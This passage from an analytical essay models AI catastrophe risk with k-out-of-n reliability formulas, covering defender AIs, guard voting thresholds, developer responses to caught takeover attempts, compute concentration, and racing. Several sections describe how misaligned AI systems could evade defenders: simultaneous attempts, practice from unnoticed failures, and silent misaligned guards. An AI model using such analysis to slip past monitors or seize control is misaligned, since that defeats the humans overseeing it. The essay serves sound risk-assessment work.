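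An example from the exchange shows how much the risk depends on k. The same author guessed that five projects, two of which had solved alignment, would be better than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The five projects make catastrophe certain if one misaligned project is enough to cause it, but carry no risk if one aligned project is enough to prevent it. The single project carries a 60% risk in both cases. If each of the five instead has an independent two-in-five chance of solving alignment, the risk is 99% when one misaligned project is enough for catastrophe and 8% when all five must be misaligned.

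However, not all the proposed benefits of a good project support k = n. If k = n, a catastrophe requires every system to be misaligned, so one aligned system protects people even if misaligned ones already exist. Sharing an alignment method lowers p, the probability that a system is misaligned, only for systems that developers have yet to build, so it helps less if a misaligned one comes first.

Suppose that any misaligned project is fatal, that each project has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and that two projects finish one after the other. Without sharing, the total risk is 36%. Now suppose that the first project, if aligned, shares its method, which has a 75% chance of making the second safe and otherwise leaves the second's risk at 20%. The total risk is then 24%. Even if the method always works, the total risk is still 20%, the same as with one project, because sharing doesn't make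 the first project safer.

Evidence that reaches every project before any of them builds a dangerous system could help more. If a second project leads to such evidence, two projects are safer than one when p falls below 10.6% for both. With five projects, p would have to fall below 4.4%. That would be hard to achieve, though a clear demonstration of power-seeking might change how every developer trains its models.

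The commenter's evidence for k = 1 is also incomplete. Terrorism shows that small groups can do serious harm despite much stronger defenders, but no lone attacker has yet caused damage on the scale of the catastrophes at issue. The argument therefore relies on future weapons, and engineered pathogens are the strongest example. It is less clear that one misaligned project would be enough for a takeover by other means.

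Theft fits the any-one structure more easily, because an outsider trying to steal a powerful model needs to break into only one project. The commenter supposed a 50% chance of hacking a single central project, or 33% for each of three projects if attackers had to split their efforts. The chance that at least one of the three is hacked is then 70%. Three projects would be safer than one only if the chance for each fell below 21%. According to the note, a single project might attract more serious attacks, so its risk could be higher than the commenter assumed.

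*Multipolar AI is Underrated* weighs the risk that many actors with advanced AI may be able to launch attacks that threaten civilisation against the risk that centralising the technology creates a single point of failure. With a single project, n = 1, so the probability of catastrophe is p whether it requires any one system to fail or all of them.

### What if none of the AIs cares about people?

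In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that making a thousand AIs doesn't help if all thousand care about slightly different strange things. They say people would flourish only if at least some of the AIs specifically wanted them to.

This is a claim about p, the probability that any given AI is misaligned, not a claim that one bad AI is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that if developers could make one in ten AIs good, people could perhaps get a tenth of the universe by making a great many AIs and hoping that the good ones strike a deal. That is close to a model in which catastrophe requires every AI to fail, except that the outcome is a matter of degree. But they object that developers are nowhere near making one in ten AIs good, because developers "grow" modern AIs by training and cannot aim precisely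 at what the AIs end up caring about.

If only one AI in a hundred cares about people, p is 0.99 and the chance that none of n AIs cares is 0.99^n, assuming independence. The table shows how slowly this chance falls as n grows, for different values of p.

| Chance that one AI fails to care (p) | 10 AIs | 100 AIs | 1,000 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
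| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

With ten AIs, a p of 0.99 makes the objection strong. With a thousand independent AIs, 0.99 is too low, because we would expect about ten of them to care about people. p would have to be about 0.9999 to keep the risk at 90%.

The AIs' failures are probably not independent, though. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic because they think nobody knows how to give an AI the right values, and that problem would affect all thousand AIs. If they are right, p^n understates the risk, and making more AIs with the same methods might not help. Arguing that one good AI would be enough does not answer them unless one also disputes how high p is or how widely the AIs share the problem.

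When p is this high, k also matters less. For five independent AIs with p = 0.99, the risk is 95% if all must fail and practically 100% if one failure is enough.

### How is the unilateralist's curse different?

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem similar to the urn argument. Several people want what is best for everyone, and each can take a certain action alone. If the action is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who mistakenly thinks it is good. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859 because he expected them to do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits, but one person was enough, and the rabbits became a notorious pest.

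In the model, an action has a true value V*, which is the same whoever takes it. Each of N people estimates this value as V* plus an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, the chance that any given person wrongly acts is p = 1 − F(−V*). The any-one formula then gives the chance that at least one person wrongly acts.

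If V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, p is 15.9%. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is 49.9%, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as passing 50%. With five, it is 58%.

The formula is the same as for the urn, but here p comes from variation in people's judgements. If everybody judged the action correctly, nobody would take it, however large the group. With the urn, by contrast, developers could all correctly agree that each project has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned AI, and the total risk would still grow with each project.

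The remedies differ as well. People who know about the unilateralist's curse can set a higher threshold for the estimated value of an action before they take it. In one of the paper's examples, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, the chance that one of four people takes an action worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%. Another remedy is to raise k. If five people act only when at least three of them think the action is good, the chance of a mistake falls from 58% to 3%. Such rules can stop a developer from starting a project by mistake, but they don't make a project safer once it goes ahead.

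Both problems can occur together. Suppose ten developers each have a 15.9% chance of wrongly deciding to launch a risky system, and each launched system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. If all these chances are independent, the overall risk of catastrophe is 28%. If all ten launched, it would be 89%.

The unilateralist's curse also applies when one party can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A safety agreement that works only if every AI developer joins would have the same weakness.

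*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the warning against acting alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. That is a reasonable objection to a general rule of deferring to the group, but it is weaker for actions that could end civilisation, because the historical record could not include a case where one did.

### What if nobody knows k?

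No such AI catastrophe has happened, so k cannot be estimated from past cases. Its value depends on how attack compares with defence, whether misaligned systems would cooperate, and what people do when AI systems disagree. It may also change over time. Crawley and Tanaka expect that more capable agents may have a lower critical population size, and recommend re-estimating it for each new generation of models. They also warn that tests on a small group cannot guarantee that a larger group is safe.

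One way to handle uncertainty about k is to calculate the risk for each plausible value and average the results, weighted by how likely each value seems. Suppose there are ten independent systems with p = 1%, and k is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The risk is 9.6% if k is 1 and 0.011% if k is 3, so the average is 4.8%. Using the average value of k, which is 2, would give only 0.43%. If the chance that k is 1 falls to 5%, and k is otherwise 3, the overall risk is 0.49%, and nearly all of it comes from the case where k is 1.

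The same method applies to the dispute over AGI projects. The next table assumes that p is 20%, with a 40% chance that one bad project is enough to cause a catastrophe and a 60% chance that one good project is enough to prevent it.

| Projects | Risk if one bad project is enough | Risk if all must be bad | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 0.8% | 20% |
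| 6 | 73.8% | 0.006% | 29.5% |
| 20 | 98.8% | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 39.5% |

Going from one project to two raises the risk by p(1 − p) in the any-one case and lowers it by the same amount in the all-must-fail case. Two projects are therefore safer than one if the any-one case is less than 50% likely, whatever the value of p. With many projects, the average risk approaches the probability of the any-one case, which is 40% here.

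The author who had argued for the value of one good project wrote in a later comment that two projects are probably better than one, and also better than six. The author had become more worried about racing between projects, but two projects also have a lower risk than one or six in the table, which assumes no racing. The best number depends on the assumed probabilities. If the any-one case is only 10% likely, three projects have the lowest risk, at 5.6%.

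## What if other systems, or people, can stop a misaligned one?

A plain k-out-of-n model counts the systems that fail and treats the rest as passive. That suits generators, since a working generator does nothing to restrain a broken one. An aligned AI system, though, might notice that another is misaligned and block it, or alert people who can. A threshold set as a share of the population accounts for this opposition only indirectly, by making k grow with n. If we model the defenders explicitly, whether adding a system raises or lowers the risk depends mostly on how well they can stop an attack.

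### A model with defenders

Suppose there are n separately trained AI systems, each independently misaligned with probability p. For simplicity, assume that every misaligned system acts on its misalignment within the period, and that all the misaligned systems make one joint attempt at a catastrophe. Each aligned system independently has probability s of stopping the attempt, which fails if at least one of them succeeds.

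A catastrophe then requires that at least one system is misaligned and that nobody stops the attempt. A given system provides no stop if it is misaligned, which has probability p, or if it is aligned but misses the attempt, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − s). These add up to 1 − s(1 − p), so the chance that none of the n systems provides a stop is (1 − s(1 − p))^n. This figure includes a harmless case, in which all n systems are aligned and would have missed an attempt, but there is no attempt to miss. That case has probability ((1 − p)(1 − s))^n, and subtracting it gives:

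risk = (1 − s(1 − p))^n − ((1 − p)(1 − s))^n

If s is 0, the aligned systems are passive and the risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the any-one formula. If s is 1, a single aligned system is enough to prevent the catastrophe and the risk is p^n, the all-must-fail formula. Intermediate values of s give risks between these two, as this illustration with p = 0.1 shows.

| Systems (n) | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
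|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 17.2% | 13.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 22.2% | 13.9% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 25.5% | 12.6% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 27.5% | 10.8% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 26.8% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 13.7% | 0.2% | 0.0006% |

With s = 0.3, the risk rises until there are three systems and then falls. It takes six systems to get below the risk of having only one. With s = 0.1, the risk peaks at 29% with seven systems and is still above 10% with twenty.

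### When does a second system help?

A second system raises the risk if s is below one half and lowers it if s is above one half, whatever the value of p. With two systems, a catastrophe happens if both are misaligned, or if exactly one is and the other fails to stop it. The risk is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p)(1 − s). With one system the risk is p, which can be written as p² + p(1 − p). Subtracting the second from the first leaves:

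change in risk = p(1 − p)(1 − 2s)

The first two factors are positive, so the sign depends only on 1 − 2s. The factor of 2 appears because either system could be the misaligned one. Each new system is a possible attacker as well as a possible defender, so it has to stop at least half of the attacks it faces to offset the risk it adds.

For larger populations, if p is small, more than one misaligned system is unlikely, so the risk is about np(1 − s)^(n − 1). Any of the n systems may be the attacker, and the other n − 1 must all miss it. Going from n systems to n + 1 multiplies the risk by (1 + 1/n)(1 − s), which is above 1 as long as n + 1 is less than 1/s. The risk therefore peaks at around 1/s systems. With p = 0.1% and s = 1%, it rises from 0.1% for one system to 3.5% for about a hundred, and it takes more than six hundred systems to bring it back to 0.1%. The risk eventually falls towards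 zero for any s above zero, but that is little reassurance if there will only ever be a handful of AI developers.

Whether aligned projects can stop a misaligned one affects how many AGI projects there should be. In the urn example, each project had a 5% chance of producing a misaligned AI, and five projects had a total risk of 23%. That calculation assumes aligned projects can't stop a misaligned one (s = 0). If each aligned project had at least about a 32% chance of stopping the attempt, five projects would be safer than one. The break-even chance is 50% for two projects and about 21% for ten. People who disagree about the number of projects may therefore agree about p but disagree about s, which is low if attack is much easier than defence.

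### What the result depends on

In this model, much of the benefit of a large population comes from defenders missing attacks independently. If they all had the same blind spots, either every aligned system could stop a given attempt or none could. With p = 0.1 and s = 0.3, the risk for ten systems would then be 46%, not 3.3%. As more systems were added, it would approach 70%, the chance that an attempt falls in a blind spot. The rule for the second system would still hold, because with two systems an attacker never faces more than one defender.

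The model also assumes that one aligned system is enough to prevent the catastrophe. If two must act, the risk peaks at 28% with five systems and is still 15% with ten. The model also assumes that the misaligned systems make a single joint attempt. If they attack separately and the defenders have to stop every attack, the risk for ten systems rises from 3.3% to 5.6%.

The model doesn't include time either, but s depends on how long an attack takes. Suppose a defender has a 5% chance each day of noticing and stopping an attack in progress. Then s is 5% for an attack that takes one day and 51% for one that takes two weeks. With p = 0.1, it takes fifty systems to bring the risk from the one-day attack back below that of a single system, whereas adding just a second system slightly reduces the risk from the two-week attack. A population that protects well against a slow takeover may therefore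 be nearly useless against a fast attack by the same AI systems.

### Guards that can do harm themselves

The model so far assumes that an aligned system can only help or do nothing. But a guard that can block other AI systems can also block them when there is no threat, for example by shutting down a hospital's systems because of a false alarm. Engineers have studied this problem since the 1960s in components that can fail either by not acting when they should or by acting when they shouldn't.

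The standard example is a relay, an electrically operated switch that may fail to close or fail to open. Suppose n relays are wired in parallel, so that current flows if any one of them is closed. Adding a relay makes the circuit more likely to close on command but less likely to open, because one relay stuck closed keeps the current flowing. If each relay fails to close with probability q₁ and fails to open with probability q₂, the circuit fails to close with probability q₁^n and fails to open with probability 1 − (1 − q₂)^n.

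More parallel relays would always be better if there were only one kind of failure, but because there are two, there is a best number. If q₁ is 20% and q₂ is 1%, the two failure probabilities add up to 21% for one relay, 6.0% for two, 3.8% for three and 4.1% for four. Three is best if both failures are equally bad and the two commands are equally frequent. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan (1963) determined the best number of redundant units for systems of this type, as Gell, Okuno and Shinofuji (1976) note in their review of earlier work. Pham (1992), in *Optimal design of parallel-series systems with competing failure modes*, later did the same for circuits built from several groups of components, allowing one failure to be worse than the other.

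The same reasoning applies to AI guards that can each intervene alone. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of an attack, that each guard independently misses it 30% of the time, and that each guard has a 1% chance of wrongly doing something just as harmful. The risk is 10% with no guards, 4.0% with one, 2.9% with two and 3.2% with three. The third guard isn't worth having because the first two have already cut the risk from the attack to 0.9%. A third can remove at most 0.9 percentage points, and it adds about one. If the chance of an attack were only 1%, even the first guard would increase the overall risk.

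### How many guards should have to agree?

One remedy is to let the guards intervene only if at least v of them vote to do so. We use v to distinguish this threshold from k. In the next table, we assume five guards that act independently. Each misses 30% of real threats and votes to intervene in 5% of harmless cases.

| Votes required (v) | Chance of missing a real threat | Chance of intervening in a harmless case |
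|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 47.2% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 0.00003% |

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Qualitative properties of profit-making k-out-of-n systems*, worked out general properties of the best threshold when the two errors have different costs. Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, then found an exact formula for it. Sah points out that such a system is k-out-of-n:G in one mode and k-out-of-n:F in the other. Here, v counts guards that work when the threat is real and guards that fail when there is no threat.

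The formula can be read as weighing evidence. Let q₁ now be the chance that a guard misses a real threat, and q₂ the chance that it votes to intervene in a harmless case. A guard is (1 − q₁)/q₂ times as likely to vote to intervene when the threat is real as when the case is harmless, which is 14 times for the guards in the table. It is (1 − q₂)/q₁ times as likely to stay silent when the case is harmless as when the threat is real, which is about 3.2 times. Two votes and three silences therefore favour a real threat by 14² to 3.17³, or about 6 to 1, while one vote and four silences favour a harmless case by about 7 to 1.

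The votes should tip the decision when this ratio is at least as large as Sah's β:

β = (chance of no threat × cost of a wrongful intervention) / (chance of a threat × cost of missing it)

Taking logarithms and solving for v gives his result. The best v is the smallest whole number that is not below:

(ln β + n × ln((1 − q₂)/q₁)) / (ln((1 − q₁)/q₂) + ln((1 − q₂)/q₁))

Suppose one case in 10,000 is a real threat. If missing it does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrongful intervention, β is about 1 and two of the five guards should be enough to intervene. If missing it does only 100 times as much harm, three should have to agree. If it does a million times as much, one vote should be enough, even though the guards would then intervene in more than a fifth of harmless cases. The formula therefore gives very low thresholds for threats that could end civilisation, provided the interventions are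 not catastrophic.

A simple majority of an odd number of guards, as in von Neumann's three-machine vote, is best if both kinds of error are equally likely and β is 1. Sah also covers guards that are more likely to vote to intervene when there is no threat than when there is one. For these guards, the best rule is either always to intervene or to require all n votes.

*Human fallibility and economic organization* treats the two-person version of this choice. The paper compares hierarchies with what economists call polyarchies.

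In a polyarchy, either of two evaluators can approve a project, while in a hierarchy both must. *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) finds that polyarchies accept more bad projects and hierarchies reject more good ones. The two rules give different results only when the evaluators disagree, in which case only the polyarchy accepts the project. Polyarchy is therefore better if the expected gains from the good projects they disagree on exceed the expected losses from the bad ones.

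If v stays fixed, there is again a best number of guards, since each new one adds false alarms. In *Optimal design of systems with competing failure modes*, Pham and Malon (1994) determine the best threshold for a given number of components, the best number for a given threshold, and the best combination of the two. If v can be adjusted, another independent guard never makes the decisions worse, though it may not improve them. For the guards in the table, v should rise by about three for every ten guards added.

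Guards also cost money. Moore and Shannon showed that enough unreliable components can make a completely reliable system. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in human organizations*, points out that this result relies on an infinite number of components, which to an economist means an infinite cost.

AI guards may be misaligned too. If a tenth of them are misaligned and stay silent during a real attack, the chance that a given guard misses it rises from 30% to 37%. With five guards and two votes required, the chance that the group misses the attack roughly doubles, from 3.1% to 6.6%. That assumes the guards are misaligned independently of each other and of the attacker.

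### What happens after a failed attempt?

The model with defenders allows only one attempt. If one misaligned system faces nine aligned ones with s = 0.3, it gets past all of them 4% of the time. If it could try ten times and nobody reacted to the failures, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 34%, though people probably would react.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Safety Cases*, a paper about structured arguments that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if deployed. They call the any-one formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, a naive model of the risk from AI systems that act alone, partly because developers may see a failed attempt and respond, for example by increasing their scrutiny of all similar systems.

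Clymer and colleagues consider a deliberately extreme response in which developers who see one clear and competent attempt withdraw all their AI systems until evaluators approve the safety case again. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developers catch any. The risk is the probability of at least one competent attempt, multiplied by the probability that, given at least one, an attempt succeeds before the developers catch any.

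Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability u, ends with the developers catching it with probability c, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If attempts come one after another and are independent, the chance that the first success comes before the first catch is:

u + (1 − u − c)u + (1 − u − c)²u + … = u/(u + c)

With u = 2% and c = 38%, this is 5%. The table assumes that each system also has a 10% chance of making one attempt.

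| Systems | Risk if nobody responds | Risk if developers withdraw everything after a catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 5.0% |

Without a response, the risk approaches 100% as systems are added, but with one it levels off at 5%. That level depends only on the ratio of u to c, so a safeguard that halves both an attempt's chance of succeeding and its chance of being caught leaves it unchanged. Attempts that fail unnoticed don't lower it either, because the developers learn nothing from them.

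Clymer and colleagues note, however, that attempts are not really independent, because a system that fails without being caught may learn something that helps it next time. They suggest allowing for this by giving systems a conservative number of failed practice attempts before measuring their chance of success. In the example, if one unnoticed failure raised u to 10% and lowered c to 30% from then on, the overall chance of success would rise from 5% to 17%.

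Developers are also unlikely to keep their systems withdrawn forever, so it matters what they fix before redeploying them. If they fix nothing, each round has the same 5% risk, and the total risk over twenty rounds is 64%. If they halve the risk of the next round each time they catch a misaligned system, the total stays below 10% however many rounds there are. Catching a misaligned system is most useful when the developers can find out why it misbehaved and correct the same flaw in the others.

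Stopping misaligned systems takes time, and Clymer and colleagues warn that AI systems which misbehave simultaneously are more likely to succeed before developers can respond. If fifty systems each make an independent attempt at the same moment with u = 2%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, as in the any-one formula. Shutting the systems down could also do great damage if hospitals, power grids or food supply chains depend on them, so developers might hesitate to carry out the response on which the 5% figure depends.

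## What if the systems are not equally risky or equally powerful?

The simple formulas assume that every AI system has the same chance of failing, and they weight all systems equally. In practice, developers take different precautions, and some systems run on far more computing power than others. Developers also compete, so the number of systems may affect how careful each developer is.

### Unequal probabilities

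Suppose system i has its own failure probability, p_i, and the systems are still independent. The formulas for the two extreme structures become products of different numbers:

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

P(all fail) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

Two systems with failure probabilities of 1% and 19% have the same average risk as two systems at 10% each. The chance that at least one fails is 19.81% for the unequal pair and 19% for the equal pair. The chance that both fail is 0.19% for the unequal pair and 1% for the equal pair. These two probabilities always add up to the expected number of failures, which is 0.2 for both pairs, so one rises by exactly as much as the other falls.

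For a threshold structure, the number of failures follows the Poisson binomial distribution, which Tang and Tang (2019) describe as a generalisation of the binomial that goes back to Poisson. The chance of exactly i failures is the sum, over every group of i systems, of the chance that those systems fail and the others behave, which is the product of their individual chances. Fifty systems have about 126 trillion groups of 25, so it is much quicker to build up the distribution one system at a time. The earlier rule for an unchanged k still works, using each new system's own p.

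The table compares two populations of five systems with the same average p. The numbers are illustrations.

| Failures needed (k) | All five at 10% | One at 42%, four at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0% | 46.5% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 0.0013% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.000007% |

Each column adds up to 50%, which is again the expected number of failures (0.5). The unequal population has a higher risk if one failure is enough and a lower risk if two or more are needed. Its number of failures also varies less. Tang and Tang give the variance as n × p̄ × (1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average probability, minus the sum of the squared differences between each p_i and p̄. That comes to 0.45 for the equal population and 0.32 for the unequal one. A system that almost never fails adds little variance, so large numbers of failures become rarer.

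### Hoeffding's theorem

*On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (Hoeffding, 1956) shows when this pattern holds. Let E be the expected number of failures, the sum of all the p_i. Among populations with the same n and E, the one with equal probabilities has the highest risk if k is at least E + 1, and the lowest risk if k is at most E.

An analyst who knows only the average p can therefore use the binomial formula as an upper limit whenever the threshold is at least one above the expected number of failures. With ten systems averaging 10%, the expected number is 1, so this works for any threshold of two or more. If three failures are needed, the binomial formula gives 7.0%, while the true risk is 6.0% if five of the systems are at 1% and five at 19%.

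The same shortcut underestimates the risk when failures are common. If ten systems have an average failure probability of 40%, the expected number of failures, E, is 4, which is above a threshold of three. The binomial formula gives a risk of 83%, but the risk is 89% if half the systems have a 10% chance of failing and the other half have a 70% chance.

The theorem does not cover values of k between E and E + 1, so it does not apply to the example with 1% and 19%, where E is 0.2 and k is 1. *The Reliability of k out of n Systems* (Boland and Proschan, 1982) covers that case by showing that, whatever E is, making the probabilities more unequal never lowers the any-one risk and never raises the all-must-fail risk.

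For other thresholds in the gap, unequal risks with the same average can either raise or lower the chance of failure. If three systems each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that a majority fails is also 50%. With the average still at 50%, that chance drops to 44% if one system is certain to fail and the other two are at 25%. It rises to 56% if one is certain to behave and the other two are at 75%.

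Boland and Proschan also compare two unequal populations with the same average p_i. The more unequal one has a lower risk if every p_i is below (k − 1)/(n − 1) and a higher risk if every p_i is above it. For a strict majority of an odd number of systems, this threshold is one half, the same critical value as in Condorcet's jury theorem.

Unequal risks matter much less for some structures than for others. If five systems have an average failure risk of 10%, the chance that at least one fails must lie between 41% and 50%. The chance that two or more fail can be as low as zero, as when one system has a 50% chance of failing and the other four never fail. Tang and Tang quote a bound by Ehm on the error from treating unequal systems as equal. For the two populations in the table, it limits the error in any probability to 11.1 percentage points, and the largest actual error is 10.3, in the chance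 of exactly one failure. The bound is less useful when three failures are needed, because the binomial figure is then less than one percentage point too high but more than eight times the true risk.

These comparisons hold the average risk fixed, but in practice making one developer more careful doesn't make another careless. If there is only enough money to improve one system, the better choice depends on how many systems must fail to cause harm. Suppose the money could cut the risk of either the 1% system or the 19% system by half a percentage point. If both must fail, improving the safer system halves the total risk, while improving the riskier one lowers it by less than 3%. If one failure is enough, improving the riskier system is slightly better. These results match Hirshleifer's best-shot and weakest-link rules, respectively. It may be harder, though, to remove half a point from a system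 already at 1%.

### Unequal power

For a catastrophe such as seizing power, how much the misaligned systems control probably matters more than how many there are. *An Algorithm for Computing the Reliability of Weighted-k-out-of-n Systems* (Wu and Chen, 1994) introduced a model for this kind of case. Each component has a positive whole-number weight, and the system fails when the total weight of the failed components reaches k. If every weight is 1, the model reduces to the ordinary k-out-of-n model.

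The method also adds components one at a time. If the next component has weight w, the total failed weight reaches k either because that component fails and the others' failed weight reaches k − w, or because it works and the others' failed weight reaches k alone. This takes about n × k steps.

In their worked example, three components have weights of 2, 6 and 4, and the threshold is 5. This is called a "weighted-5-out-of-3" system; k can be larger than n because it counts weight. They add up the weights of working components, but the same calculation applies to failed ones. The component with weight 6 can reach the threshold alone, while the other two can reach it only together. If each component fails independently with probability 0.1, the chance that the failed weight reaches the threshold is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1², or 10.9%.

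Suppose a catastrophe requires misaligned systems to control at least half of the computing power that AI systems use. With five equal systems and p = 0.1, three must fail, and the risk is 0.86%. If three systems have shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, the largest is enough by itself and the other two together are not. The risk is then 10%, the same as with a single system, no matter how likely the two smaller systems are to fail.

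The average p can therefore be very misleading. With an average of 10%, the risk is 1% if the largest system is at 1% and the others are at 14.5%, but 28% if the largest is at 28% and the others are at 1%.

Shares affect the risk only by determining which groups can reach the threshold. Systems with shares of 49%, 49% and 2% have the same risk as three equal ones, 2.8%, because any two of them make up at least half. If the shares shift to 51%, 47% and 2%, the risk jumps to 10%.

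### How concentrated is frontier AI?

Computing power is one rough measure of weight. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The median estimates, with approximate shares of the five-developer total in parentheses, are 1.74 million for OpenAI (28%), 1.58 million for Google DeepMind (26%), 1.19 million for Anthropic (19%), 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs (16%) and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (10%).

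No developer accounts for close to half of that total. The estimates are uncertain, and DeepMind's 90% interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million. But DeepMind's share would still be 44% if its figure were at the top of its interval and the other four developers' figures were at the bottom of theirs.

The next table treats each developer, with all its AI systems, as one component. It assumes that each component fails independently with probability 0.1, an illustrative value and not an estimate for any of these companies.

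| Share of compute needed | Five equal developers | Epoch AI's median shares | Shares of 60%, 20% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.86% | 1.5% | 10% |
| One third | 8.1% | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| One quarter | 8.1% | 21.3% | 10.9% |

With a threshold of one half, Epoch AI's shares are riskier than five equal ones because OpenAI and DeepMind together would reach the threshold. With a threshold of one third, they are slightly safer because some pairs that would have reached it with equal shares now fall short. With a threshold of one quarter, either OpenAI or DeepMind would reach it alone. Concentration can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on the threshold, which nobody has measured.

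The result is also sensitive to small changes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to rent a data centre from xAI, now part of SpaceX, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If that amount were moved from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the 2025 figures, any two of the three largest developers would reach one half, and Meta and SpaceXAI would no longer affect the result. The risk would rise from 1.5% to 2.8%. Some of these combinations clear or miss the threshold by a fraction of a percentage point, far less than the uncertainty in the estimates, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

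Whether a threshold is reached also depends on which total the compute is measured against. According to the same analysis, the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used 10% to 15%. If the threshold were half of the world's AI compute, it might not be reached even if all five failed. However, much of the rest runs things like the recommender systems behind social media feeds, which would be no help against a misaligned AI. It would make more sense to set the threshold as a share of the compute that could be used for or against an attempt.

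These shares may soon change. Epoch AI gives a deliberately naive illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows 33% faster each year than the world's. On those assumptions, their combined share would pass one half in a little over three years and reach about 80% within five.

Shares of compute look different again when measured by ownership rather than use. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of AI compute, up from 63% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. If a cloud company could cut off a misaligned system running on its machines, the customer's share of compute would overstate that system's power. The cutoff would help only if the cloud company noticed the problem in time and was willing to disconnect a major customer.

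### When p depends on the number of systems

In every formula so far, p stays the same when a system joins the population. If a single developer carries a 10% risk and one failure is enough for catastrophe, five independent developers can keep the total at 10% only if each has a p of about 2.1%, and ten only if each has a p of about 1.05%. To hold the total steady, each new developer therefore has to reduce the others' risk as well as keep its own low.

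When more systems must fail to cause a catastrophe, p can be higher without pushing the total risk above 10%. If a majority of five must fail, p can be as high as about 25%. If all five must fail, it can be as high as 63%. The effect of competition on p is therefore most worrying for low-threshold catastrophes, where extra developers already do the most harm.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition might raise p. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

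A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. With e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no team would do better by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now has an extra ε chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. When s is below 1, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level each chooses.

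Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with e = 0.5. A larger μ means capability matters more for winning and skimping on safety matters less.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
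| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8.

Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in this model, so adding teams doesn't add more chances of disaster. All the extra risk comes from the winner's lower safety level. The argument that every project adds another chance of disaster instead assumes that each project's probability of disaster, p, stays fixed while the number of chances grows. Both effects could operate at once, but it would be wrong to put the model's p into the any-one formula, because teams that could also die from a rival's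 failure would have different incentives and might choose different safety levels.

The model also assumes that any increase in safety slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter objects that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. That would set a minimum for s, at least for failures that customers would notice. It would offer less protection against a misaligned AI that behaves well until it has a chance to act.

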